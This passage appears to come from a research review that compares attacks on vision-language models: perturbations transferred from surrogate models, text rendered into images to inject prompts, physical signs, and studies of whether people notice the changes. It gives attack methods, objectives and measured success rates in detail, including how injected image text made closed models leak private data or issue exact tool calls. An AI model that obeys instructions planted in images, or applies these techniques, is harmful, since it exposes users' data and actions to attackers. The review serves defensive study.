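Several attacks published in 2026 refine feature matching. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRAF-Attack, which starts with a coarse version of the target image and sharpens it in stages. It also matches features from the middle layers of the surrogates, whereas earlier attacks used only the last layer. In a test on 100 image pairs against GPT-5.4, leaving out the middle layers reduced the success rate from 69% to 36%.

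IAU-FOA, Jia and colleagues' attack, makes five copies of the picture in each round, with random colour shifts and brightness ranging from a quarter of the original to four times it. It averages the copies' gradients, so the perturbation depends less on how any one system processes light and colour. Removing this step lowered average success on six closed models from 85.5% to 67.5%, again on 100 pairs.

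*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents VISTA, an attack that concentrates the perturbation in the areas of an image that most affect a model's answer. To find those areas, VISTA covers different parts of the image, queries a vision-language model about it each time, and records how much the answer changes. One version sends these queries to an open-weight model and never queries the closed target. The other queries the target 121 times per image, so it combines transfer with querying.

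The tests of the four attacks differed in some ways, but all used a perturbation budget of 16 and small images of 224 × 224 pixels. In each test, an AI judge compared the model's descriptions of the altered and target images.

| Attack | Surrogates | Image pairs | Similarity needed | Closed models tested | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRA-Attack | 3 | 1,000 | Above 0.5 | GPT-5.2 and 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | 44.5% to 76.8% |
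| PRAF-Attack | 5 | 1,000 | Above 0.5 | GPT-4o and 5.4, Claude 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 | 60.8% to 92.5% |
| IAU-FOA, main test | 5 | 1,000 | At least 0.5 | GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash | 67.2% to 82.2% |
| IAU-FOA, August 2026 | 5 | 1,000 | At least 0.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.7% to 81.2% |
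| VISTA, no queries to target | 8 | 100 | At least 0.3 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64% to 93% |
| VISTA, 121 queries per image | 8 | 100 | At least 0.3 | The same three | 70% to 97% |

Three of these studies tested attacks on GPT-5.4, so their results can show how fast the attacks improved. FRA-Attack succeeded 44.5% of the time, PRAF-Attack 60.8% and IAU-FOA 67.2%. The studies worded the request for a description differently and did not all use the same surrogates, but all three also tested M-Attack, a 2025 method, on GPT-5.4. Its success rates were similar across the studies, at 23.4%, 23.0% and 21.9%, so most of the difference between the newer attacks is likely to be real.

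The August test of IAU-FOA is the best evidence on recent models. The attack succeeded an average of 66.7% of the time across five models, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier attack in the comparison. Its success rate was 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% on GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The average success rate on the six older models was 75.0%, but the newer models may not be more robust. Jia and colleagues chose some of the attack's settings by measuring success on those six closed models, which may have slightly inflated the average. An attacker who could not query the target could not choose settings this way. PRAF-Attack was more successful on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%), so a newer version is not always harder to fool.

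Extended reasoning before answering made little difference to FRA-Attack's success rate, which rose from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and fell from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the perturbation corrupts what the model perceives, and that further reasoning from the same misleading features cannot correct it.

VISTA's large lead over older attacks on Claude is doubtful, though its own success rates may be sound. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that M-Attack succeeded on only 9% of images with Claude Sonnet 4.6, against 64% for their own attack without queries. With the same model, budget and similarity threshold, Yuan and colleagues measured 77% for M-Attack and 92.1% for FRA-Attack. Jia and colleagues measured 42.5% for M-Attack on this model, even under the stricter threshold of 0.5. The low 9% baseline probably comes from a difference in how Abdelnaby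 and Elmahallawy ran M-Attack or queried Claude.

These attacks compute a new perturbation for every picture, which took PRAF-Attack an average of 109 seconds. *Make Anything Match Your Target* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents TarVRoM-Attack, which is designed to find a universal perturbation, a single pattern that can be added to many different pictures to move them all towards one target. This is harder because the pattern cannot exploit the details of each picture, but an attacker can reuse it with almost no further computation.

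### How much the success criterion matters

Yuan and colleagues rescored their results at four similarity thresholds, using the same perturbed images and model descriptions, so only the definition of success changed.

| Closed model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 72.9% | 46.1% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
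| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | 92.7% | 74.0% | 59.9% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 79.7% | 51.0% | 34.8% | 4.6% |

FRA-Attack succeeds between 44.5% and 76.8% of the time at the usual threshold of 0.5, and between 3.3% and 15% at 0.9. Its reported success rate therefore depends heavily on the threshold. On GPT-5.4, the rate is 75% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.9.

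The judge's instructions assign scores from 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or lack details, and from 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that are related but not very similar. A score of 1 means nearly identical in meaning. A threshold of 0.9 therefore requires something close to a paraphrase, which is more than many attackers need. At a threshold of 0.3, the two descriptions may not share a subject.

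Some results suggest that the 0.3 threshold is too lenient in some cases. Yuan and colleagues also tried four older attacks on six closed and six open models, and at this threshold none succeeded more than 11% of the time on eleven of the twelve. The exception is the open-weight Gemma-3-27B-it, where the same attacks scored between 54% and 68%. At a threshold of 0.5, their rates on Gemma dropped to between 9% and 16%. It is more likely that the looser threshold counted vague resemblances between Gemma's descriptions as successes than that four attacks that failed elsewhere all worked on one model. The judge itself seems reasonably reliable. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had people check 300 of its decisions at the 0.3 threshold, and the reviewers agreed with 93.7% of them.

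Measured by keyword counts, the attack usually conveys part of the target scene and only sometimes all of it. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o pick up to three nouns naming the main subjects of the target image, then checked whether they appeared in the attacked model's description of the altered image. On GPT-5.4, at least one noun appeared 73% of the time, a majority of them 52% and all of them 20%. On Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 92%, 76% and 28%.

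### Smaller budgets and processed images

Transfer attacks, which are made without the target's weights, need larger and more visible pixel changes than attacks with full access, and their results are less precise. Averaged across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, FRA-Attack succeeded 4% of the time with a budget of 4, 28.3% with 8, 60% with 16 and 80% with 32. Bailey and colleagues, who had the weights of their much older target, needed a budget of only 4 to make it output an exact sentence 94% of the time.

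Ordinary JPEG compression offers little protection. At a common quality setting, FRA-Attack still succeeded on 80% of images with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 82% without compression. Cropping the edges of the image did not reduce the success rate on any of the three models. A slight blur worked much better, cutting the rate to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6, 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and 3% on GPT-5.4.

IAU-FOA held up better against most of the processing that Jia and colleagues tried. Its average across six closed models fell from 85.5% to 80.3% after compression and to 60.5% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The most effective defence, a neural network that tries to restore the clean picture, lowered it to 58.7%. Each test used only 100 image pairs per model, so differences of a few points mean little.

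### Why an exact string is harder to transfer

An exact action requires one string out of the N to the power L that a vocabulary of N tokens allows at length L. A changed description succeeds with any string that the judge accepts, so its chance of success is a sum:

P(success) = Σ P(s | T, V), taken over every acceptable string s

A single unexpected word can ruin a tool call but seldom ruins a description, which can be worded in many ways. A caption with twelve places where any of three wordings would do has 3¹² = 531,441 acceptable versions. If a transferred image gives each of the 30 tokens in a tool call a 90% probability, provided the earlier ones are correct, the complete call appears only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

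The number of possible strings is only part of the explanation. Attackers with full access to the model produced exact strings more easily than false beliefs, even though far more strings express a false belief. The optimiser could calculate how each pixel affected the probability of each target token and raise those probabilities directly. A feature-matching attack has no tokens in its loss. It can give an image of a duck encoder features similar to those of a fire hydrant, but it doesn't optimise for a particular function name or argument. The closed model may also tokenise text differently from any surrogate and use a different format for tool calls.

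An attacker can try to get around this by using a picture of a written instruction as the target image. Chen and colleagues included such a method when they compared transferred perturbations with rendered text.

Yang and colleagues designed their CrossMPI attack for prompt injection and report a success rate of 66.36% in their black-box setting. This is close to IAU-FOA's average on the newest closed models, but the two numbers measure different things. CrossMPI's attacker knows the exact wording of the user's prompt, whereas IAU-FOA does not use the prompt. "Black-box" also refers only to what the attacker can see, so the term can apply to attacks on open-weight models. The 66.36% therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a stranger's image would hijack GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 when the attacker does not know the user's request.

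### What a false description can do

A false description matters when a person or program bases a decision on it. A shopping agent that compares products by their photographs might reject a suitable item or put the wrong one in the cart. The attacker doesn't need to write a tool call, because the agent already has permission to buy and makes the call itself.

However, the high success rates reported in 2026 don't directly apply to a dishonest seller. The tests replaced one subject with another, often an unrelated one, and told the judge to ignore fine details. A seller may want to change only a detail, such as a jacket's colour. If the source image shows a blue jacket and the target a red one, an honest description of the source could score above 0.5 without any attack.

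The seller also controls less of what the model sees. In the tests, the attacker could alter every pixel, and the model only had to describe the picture. On a shopping page, the title, price and reviews may contradict the photograph. Yuan and colleagues did not design FRA-Attack for text-heavy screenshots, and they leave its effect on question answering to future work.

Automated image moderation resembles the experiments more closely, because the uploader controls the whole picture and the model's job is to say what it shows. A perturbation that makes a banned image look harmless to the model could get it published without any tool call. Similar risks arise when a model describes photographs for blind users or checks pictures submitted with an insurance claim. Yuan and colleagues conclude that safety-critical decisions should not rely solely on a vision-language model.

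A false description gives the attacker much less control than an injected command. The attacker cannot use it alone to tell an assistant to forward a user's emails or open a chosen web address. The damage depends on what the assistant would do if the description were true, and an attacker who wants anything else has to inject an instruction.

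## Rendered text against closed models, and the direct comparison

Transferred perturbations can make a closed model misdescribe a picture, but they give the attacker little control over exact words. Current closed models read text in pictures well, so an attacker can instead write the instruction into the image and spell out an email address or the name of a tool. Getting the model to obey is harder. Several research groups have measured how often closed models obey such instructions, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues tested rendered text and perturbations on the same tasks.

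### Pop-ups, web pages and product photographs

Some of the highest attack success rates come from tests on agents that operate a browser or a desktop. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added pop-up windows to two existing test environments and counted how often agents clicked on them. The agents clicked 86% of the time on average, and their success at the user's own task fell by 47%. Telling agents to ignore pop-ups or labelling the pop-ups as advertisements made little difference. A click is a real action, but the agent only has to press a button that the attacker has drawn, so the 86% is better evidence of how easily agents get distracted than of how precisely an attacker can control them.

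*VPI-Bench* (2025) has 306 test cases on five platforms. In each, an agent working on a user's task encounters a web page containing malicious visual instructions. The attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time on agents that control a whole computer and up to 100% on agents that control a browser, though a typical agent may do better than these maximums. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, the best of many combinations of wording and placement succeeded 64% of the time on GPT-4-turbo, under limits meant to keep the text inconspicuous. However, Chen and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment had no competing request from a user.

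In *AgentTypo*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) made an earlier direct comparison of rendered text with the perturbation attack that Wu and colleagues had computed on CLIP models. The comparison used 77 attack tasks on the shop, classifieds site and forum that Wu and colleagues had set up.

AgentTypo first decides how to draw the text. A search program tries different positions, font sizes, colours and degrees of transparency, and looks for the lowest value of

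L = −(average similarity between the instruction and the captions) + 10 × D

Several stand-in models caption the altered picture, and D measures how different that picture looks from the original. The program therefore selects text that models repeat accurately and that changes the picture little. In a further stage, a language model rewrites the instruction for up to 20 rounds, using the agent's reactions and a store of wordings that have worked before.

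The table shows the results when the attacker could change only the image. An attack counted as successful only if it achieved the attacker's goal in all three trials.

| Model running the agent | Perturbation | Rendered text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 22% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12% | 37% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14% | 31% |

The gap between the two attacks depended on what the attacker wanted the agent to report. Rendered text made agents report a wrong colour 42% of the time, compared with 14% for the perturbation. For a wrong email address, the rates were 65% and 0%. Li and colleagues explain that a perturbation can suggest a simple property such as a colour but cannot encode precise characters.

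The comparison was uneven because rendered text's rewriting stage used feedback from the agent and the perturbation attack did not. But that feedback explains only part of rendered text's lead. The drawing stage uses no feedback, and on its own, with the same wording as the perturbation attack, it succeeded 32% to 45% of the time across the five models. The perturbation attack succeeded 15% to 26% of the time, even though its attacker could also add text to the page description in this test.

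The agent's design probably helped the attack too. Its model captions every picture on the page, and the agent receives the captions as text. If a caption repeats the attacker's sentence, the instruction reaches the model twice, once in the picture and once in the caption.

Printed text can also inject prompts through a camera. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who places a sign, poster or bag where a camera will see it, but who cannot query the system and does not know what the user will ask. The attacker tests candidate wordings beforehand to find ones that models reliably read and follow, then picks a spot where the text is likely to hold the model's attention without looking out of place.

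Ling and colleagues tested ten models on answering questions, planning and navigation. Attack success rates in simulated environments ranged from 70% to 98%. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, the attack worked more than 80% of the time under changes in distance, text angle and lighting. The attacker wanted an output with a particular meaning, so these results mostly show steered answers rather than exact actions. In a small demonstration, four models tended to follow signs that addressed them by the name in their instructions. A product's name is usually public, so an attacker could do this without any access to the system.

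### The same words, typed and rendered

None of these studies shows whether a model is more or less likely to follow words because they appear in an image. Balakrishnan and colleagues at Cisco tested this by submitting their 1,000 harmful prompts both as typed text and as images rendered at different font sizes. The table compares the typed prompts with the most successful font size for each model.

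| Model | Typed text | Rendered text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

GPT-4o complied with typed prompts almost five times as often as with rendered ones, and Claude did so about twice as often. Poor legibility is unlikely to explain this, because the success rate stopped rising once the letters reached 10 or 12 pixels. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that rendering gives these two models some protection that the other two lack.

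Some of the drop may come from the kind of prompt. The set included gibberish strings computed with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which succeeded 76.4% of the time on GPT-4o when typed but 4.9% when rendered. That method optimises a particular sequence of text tokens, which the model does not receive when the string is shown as an image. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-VL complied with the gibberish about equally often in both forms. Prompts in ordinary language also became less effective on GPT-4o, with the success rate for one group of automatically refined jailbreaks falling from 71.2% to 38.4%.

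The same researchers used two embedding models, which turn text and images into comparable lists of numbers, to measure the distance between each picture and its typed text. Across font sizes, a smaller distance went with a higher success rate on all four target models, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. The pattern does not hold across kinds of prompt. Pictures of gibberish were slightly closer to their text than pictures of the refined jailbreaks were, yet they succeeded far less often on GPT-4o. The distance probably reflects how easily a model can read the text more than how likely it is to follow it.

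As in the font-size tests, the typed request told the models to follow the image, and the researchers had switched off the guardrails on the three proprietary models. Chen and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the user wants something other than what the image instructs.

### Asking for the start of an answer

Most written injections describe a task and ask the model to do it instead of what the user requested. Repeat-After-Me, an attack by Chen and colleagues, uses a single line at the top of the image and only asks the model to begin its response with a certain string. If the attacker wants a tool call, the string is the complete call with its arguments. If the attacker wants private information, they don't know the value in advance, so the string is the start of a sentence that would naturally end with it.

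The way language models generate text makes this effective. The probability that the model reveals a secret after a chosen opening is

P(opening, secret | T, V) = P(opening | T, V) × P(secret | opening, T, V)

where T is the user's request and V the image, as before. The attacker's line only has to raise the first factor. The second is often high already, because the model tends to finish a sentence it has begun. Suppose a model would reveal the secret in response to a direct demand 1% of the time. If the image makes it write the opening 60% of the time, and it completes 90% of those sentences, the secret appears in 54% of responses. (These numbers are made up.) The model can also write the string and then answer the user's question, so it does not have to choose between the two instructions.

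The attacker then improves the wording with the loop described earlier, which runs for up to 50 rounds with 32 candidates per round. Claude Opus 4.6 writes the candidates and scores the target's replies from 1 to 10. A reply that calls the right tool with the wrong arguments can earn a better score than one that ignores the instruction, so the loop can improve on partial successes. The search stops at the first reply that meets the success threshold. A fixed rule, rather than an AI judge, makes the final decision on whether the attack succeeded.

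Chen and colleagues also kept a library of wordings. They had a coding assistant look for patterns in the records of successful attacks, and used those patterns as starting points for later attacks.

### One hundred documents, two goals, six models

The tests used 100 document images from DocVQA, a public collection of questions about scanned documents. In each test, a user asked a specific question about the document, and the attacker could change only the image. The researchers set the attacker two goals:

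- **Private data.** The developer's instructions contained invented personal details about a user and told the model not to reveal them. The attack succeeded if the reply contained the particular detail the attacker wanted, such as a health condition.
- **Tool call.** The developer's instructions described a tool and told the model to call it only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attack succeeded only if the model called that tool in its native format with exactly the attacker's arguments. Code that described the call did not count.

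Chen and colleagues compared their attack with four others on three closed models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on three open-weight models. ARE is the perturbation attack by Wu and colleagues, computed on four CLIP encoders. TransferEns, which Chen and colleagues built themselves, optimises the image on three small open-weight vision-language models until they produce the target string. CoTTA, by Ding, Xia and colleagues, combines faint text with a computed perturbation. The fourth attack writes a plain instruction into the image, in the style of *VPI-Bench*.

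| Closed model and goal | ARE | TransferEns | CoTTA | Plain instruction | Repeat-After-Me |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, private data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5, private data | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, private data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5, tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tool call | 0% | 0% | 10% | 18% | 85% |

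On the open-weight models, Repeat-After-Me succeeded at least 82% of the time for both goals, while ARE and TransferEns again scored 0%.

ARE and TransferEns failed even though the researchers let them change pixels by any amount. An attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed would also have to keep the changes small. The TransferEns result is especially informative because two of its surrogates were smaller models from the same families as two of the targets, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B. The table covers only the six targets, so it remains uncertain whether the optimisation worked on the surrogates and failed only in transfer.

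The advantage over plain instructions came from different parts of the method on different models. The next table gives success rates for exact tool calls as the researchers added each part.

| Version of the attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of three open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0% | 9% | 18% | 8% |
| Asking for the string | 4% | 6% | 32% | 49% |
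| Plus library | 6% | 6% | 75% | 73% |
| Plus refinement | 47% | 47% | 85% | 94% |

Asking for the string made a large difference on the open-weight models and a moderate one on Gemini. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 mostly resisted until the attacker could refine the wording against them. Successful attacks took a median of one round on Gemini, 12 on GPT-5.5 (about 380 queries), and 17 on Claude (about 540 queries).

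### How fair is the comparison?

The table compares an attacker who could query the target up to 1,600 times with attackers who never queried it. Part of rendered text's lead must come from this difference.

The advantage is absent in the row for asking for the string, where the attacker uses one ready-made wording. In that row, rendered text succeeds 4%, 6% and 32% of the time on the three closed models, compared with 0%, 0% and 10% for CoTTA, the best of the three methods that compute a perturbation. The comparison in the library row is less fair, because its wordings came from attacks that had already queried these models.

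The lead on Gemini is clear, but the difference on Claude is small enough to be due to chance. If both methods worked equally well on Claude, all four successes in the 200 attempts would come from rendered text about 6% of the time.

A transfer experiment gives a closer comparison because its injections, like perturbations computed on surrogates, were prepared without using the target model. Chen and colleagues took injections refined on Claude Opus 4.7 and tried them unchanged on other closed models. The injections produced the exact tool call 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while ARE and TransferEns never succeeded.

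The paper reports that 46% of the injections that worked on Claude also worked on Gemini, but that figure comes from dividing the 39% by Gemini's own 85%. The absolute rates are safer to use than this share.

The main experiment also let the attacker know the user's question. To test an attacker who doesn't know it, the researchers drew each refined line on a different document and paired it with a different question. The lines then worked 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, down from 47% and 85%. Neither test changed both the model and the question, and an attacker who can't guess either would presumably do worse.

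However, nobody in this comparison tried the perturbations 1,600 times. ARE and TransferEns each failed in all 600 attempts on the three closed models. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, a method would still be more likely than not to fail 600 times in a row, but it would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,600 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰⁰).

In practice, repeated attempts on one document would not be independent, and an attacker using perturbations would have a hard time learning from them. When the model ignores a perturbation, its reply doesn't show which of several million pixel values to change, whereas a reply in which the model almost obeys a written instruction can help the attacker reword it. Queries are therefore unlikely to help perturbations as much as they help text, but the experiment did not test this.

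The comparison may also understate the rival methods, because Chen and colleagues ran them themselves and had less reason to tune them than their own attack. The original papers for ARE, CoTTA and *VPI-Bench* all reported some success on closed models. Wu and colleagues reported that ARE's transferred perturbation achieved the attacker's goal in 19% of tasks, and Li and colleagues independently measured 23% with GPT-4o, so the attack works to some extent in the setting it was designed for. Its 0% on exact tool calls is consistent with the 0% that Li and colleagues found for email addresses, which makes the harder goal a more likely cause than careless testing.

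ARE and CoTTA were also limited to producing images at the fixed low resolution that CLIP accepts, while scanned documents are usually much larger. Chen and colleagues built TransferEns partly to test whether resolution was the problem. TransferEns could work on larger images but still scored 0%, which suggests that resolution was not the main obstacle for perturbations.

The absolute success rates of Repeat-After-Me may overstate how well the attack works against many agents. In the tests on closed models, Chen and colleagues placed the image in the user's turn, as if the user had attached it. An agent that takes a screenshot or opens a file usually receives the image as a tool result. They expect the attack to work less well there, because developers train models to give tool results less authority than users, but they did not test this. Success also depended on how the text was presented.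 Moving the line from the top of the page to the middle reduced exact tool calls on GPT-5.5 from 47% to 0%. Font size, contrast and simple defences also affected the success rate.

### CoTTA and its earlier success

CoTTA's designers reported much better results for it than Chen and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues group it in one passage with methods that write an instruction into the image, and in another they call it an imperceptible perturbation. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced CoTTA, shows that it both writes an instruction into the image and adds an imperceptible perturbation. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Adversarial Prompt Injection Attack on Multimodal Large Language Models*.

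CoTTA first lays the attacker's words over the centre of the picture by shifting every pixel under the letters by 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. It then computes a perturbation over the whole picture, and keeps the combined change within a budget of 16. In each of 300 rounds it adjusts the perturbation along with the size and angle of the letters. The aim is to increase

S = cos(f(V′), f(G)) + cos(f(V′), g(p)) + average patch similarity

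Here V′ is the altered picture, G is a picture of the attacker's words on a black background, and p is those words as text. f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders, and the last term compares individual patches of V′ and G. The attack pulls the photograph towards a picture of writing, whereas the attacks in the previous section pulled it towards a picture of an object. CoTTA also alters G slightly in every round to bring it closer to the meaning of the text and keep it from drifting towards V′.

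Ding and colleagues tested two short target outputs on closed models. In one test, the user asked for a description of a photograph, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend searching for a certain website. In the other, the user asked a science question about an image, and the attacker wanted the model to reply with a phrase rejecting all the answer choices.

| Closed model | Recommendation | Rejecting all answers |
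|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% |

The researchers say they required the exact target sentence, but they counted an attack as a success if an AI judge rated the reply's similarity to the target above 0.3. For the recommendation on GPT-4o, similarity averaged 0.339 over all 100 images. Even if every failure scored zero, the 74 successes averaged at most 0.46 (0.339 ÷ 0.74), so many of them cannot have matched the target closely.

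The test with science questions is stronger evidence. On GPT-4o, the average similarity was 0.820 and the success rate was 82%, so nearly every success scored close to 1. Two weaker attacks almost never produced the phrase on the same questions, so the model would not have given it anyway. A faint change to an image, computed on surrogate models, can therefore make some closed models reply with a few exact words instead of an answer.

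The perturbation accounted for much of this success. When Ding and colleagues removed the hidden letters, success on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 54% in the description test. They observed that the letters alone had little effect unless the user asked whether the picture contained text. An older attack that uses no hidden letters also had success rates of 42% on GPT-4o, 22% on GPT-5 and 69% on Gemini 2.5 when they gave it a picture of the words as its target. These results qualify the claim by Li and colleagues that perturbations cannot carry precise text, because they show that perturbations can carry a short phrase to some models, at least approximately.

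Several differences could explain the fall from more than 50% on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to 10% or less on their successors. A tool call is much longer than a three-word phrase and has to be exact. Chen and colleagues also used newer models and scanned documents, which are already full of other text. Because all of these differ between the two papers, we can't tell which mattered most. The Claude models resisted CoTTA in both papers.

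CoTTA combines faint rendered text with a perturbation, so its 10% on Gemini 3.1 Pro cannot be credited to either one alone. The two attacks that used only perturbations produced no tool calls or private details.

### Instructions that the model could not read

One experiment appears to contradict the success of rendered text. In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) report that an attack from earlier research, which embeds instructions in images alone, had a 0% success rate in every scenario they tested. They built two agents, one that writes recipes from photographs of ingredients and one that writes poems about landscapes, and ran each on two open-weight models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. The attacker tried to make the agents edit a text or judge the sentiment of a sentence instead.

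That attack computed a perturbation that moved the image's features towards those of a malicious instruction, without adding any text a model could read. The result is further evidence that perturbations alone make poor injections, but little evidence about rendered text. It also shows the same failure in small open-weight models whose makers presumably put less effort into defending them than the makers of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 did.

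Wang and colleagues' CrossInject method succeeded between 8% and 97% of the time, depending on the agent, the task and where the attacker hid the instruction. The attacker writes the instruction into a document or web page that the agent reads, adds an optimised string to the user's typed command, and perturbs the image. To perturb the image, the attacker uses an AI image generator to draw a scene that illustrates the instruction, then pulls the photograph's features towards that scene, within a perturbation budget of 16.

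In the sentiment task with a local document, removing the perturbation from the image lowered average success across the agents and models from 90% to 72%. Random noise of the same size did no better than an unaltered image. The perturbation thus made the agents more likely to follow an instruction they had already received in words.

In a small test with a toy-sized vehicle, a command to drive past a stop sign worked in 4 of 10 trials. The full attack, which included a perturbed patch on the sign, worked in 9 of 10. The attacker controlled both the command and the sign.

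An attacker who can only plant an image cannot control what the user types, so the image must also contain the words, either faintly, as in CoTTA, or in plain sight, as in Repeat-After-Me.

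## Whether people and filters notice the attack

Rendered text has a better record than perturbations of making closed models take exact actions, so the advantage of perturbations would mainly be stealth. Wu and colleagues argued that a doctored photograph is harder to detect than a line of text, but they did not test this. Detection depends heavily on whether the check is done by a person looking at the image, a filter extracting its text with OCR, or the model flagging the content.

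### A person looking at a perturbed image

Researchers often support a claim of invisibility with the perturbation budget and one or two similarity scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions of two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the typical size of the pixel changes:

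PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / r)

where r is the root-mean-square change, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large changes. *Seeing No Evil* (2026), which presents a jailbreak that draws a model's attention away from its safety instructions, reports an SSIM of 0.990 at a budget of 16 and calls the altered image visually indistinguishable from the original. The value of r was 9.92, which gives a PSNR of 28.2 decibels. A typical pixel value had therefore moved by about 10 of the permitted 16 levels.

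Such scores are hard to compare between papers. At the same budget of 8, *Seeing No Evil* reports an SSIM of 0.998, while *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports 0.892. The gap must come from the images, the attacks or how each team calculated the score.

The second paper also uses LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images and equals 0 when the images are identical. The perturbed images averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for a nearly lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the image. The paper concludes that people could see the change on close inspection in a minority of images, and it does not claim that the change is invisible.

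Asking people is more informative. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed participants 50 images, half of them altered by their transfer attack, M-Attack-V2, and asked which were perturbed. The table shows the participants' answers alongside the attack's success at making three closed models misdescribe images, which the researchers measured separately on 100 image pairs.

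| Budget | Perturbed images people spotted | Clean images people wrongly flagged | Success on GPT-6 Astra | Success on Gemini 3.8 Flash | Success on Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 13% | 20% | 57% |
| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 44% | 69% | 98% |
| 16 | 42% | 2% | 68% | 94% | 100% |

At a budget of 16, which many of the transfer attacks use, people who knew what to look for found two in five perturbed images. "Imperceptible" is too strong a word for that budget, though the attack still has a good chance of going unnoticed. If being spotted and fooling the model are independent, the attack on GPT-6 Astra succeeds unnoticed 39% of the time at a budget of 16 (0.58 unnoticed × 0.68 successful) and 32% of the time at 8. On Grok 4.7, the attacker does better with the smaller budget, succeeding unnoticed 71% of the time at 8 and 58% at 16. The success rates are noisy,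 and in another run at a budget of 16, Zhao and colleagues measured 60% on GPT-6 Astra rather than 68%.

The study also made the viewers' job easier than it would be in practice, because half of the images were perturbed. Suppose a moderator as accurate as the study's viewers checks 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are perturbed. The moderator would catch 42 of them but also flag about 2,000 clean images, so only about one flag in 49 would be correct.

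In a second study, ten participants saw 40 perturbed images, ten from each of four attacks. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. Participants picked 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images and 84% of those from an older attack called AnyAttack. Because each participant had to choose 20 of the 40 images, the average across the four attacks was bound to be 50%. The result shows that M-Attack-V2 is less conspicuous than AnyAttack, but not that 68% of its images would escape notice.

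People are least likely to notice a perturbation when the attacker has the target model's weights, because the attacker can then make much smaller changes. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes such an attack with perturbation budgets of 4 or less, but does not test whether it transfers to other models or survives re-encoding.

### What hiding costs rendered text

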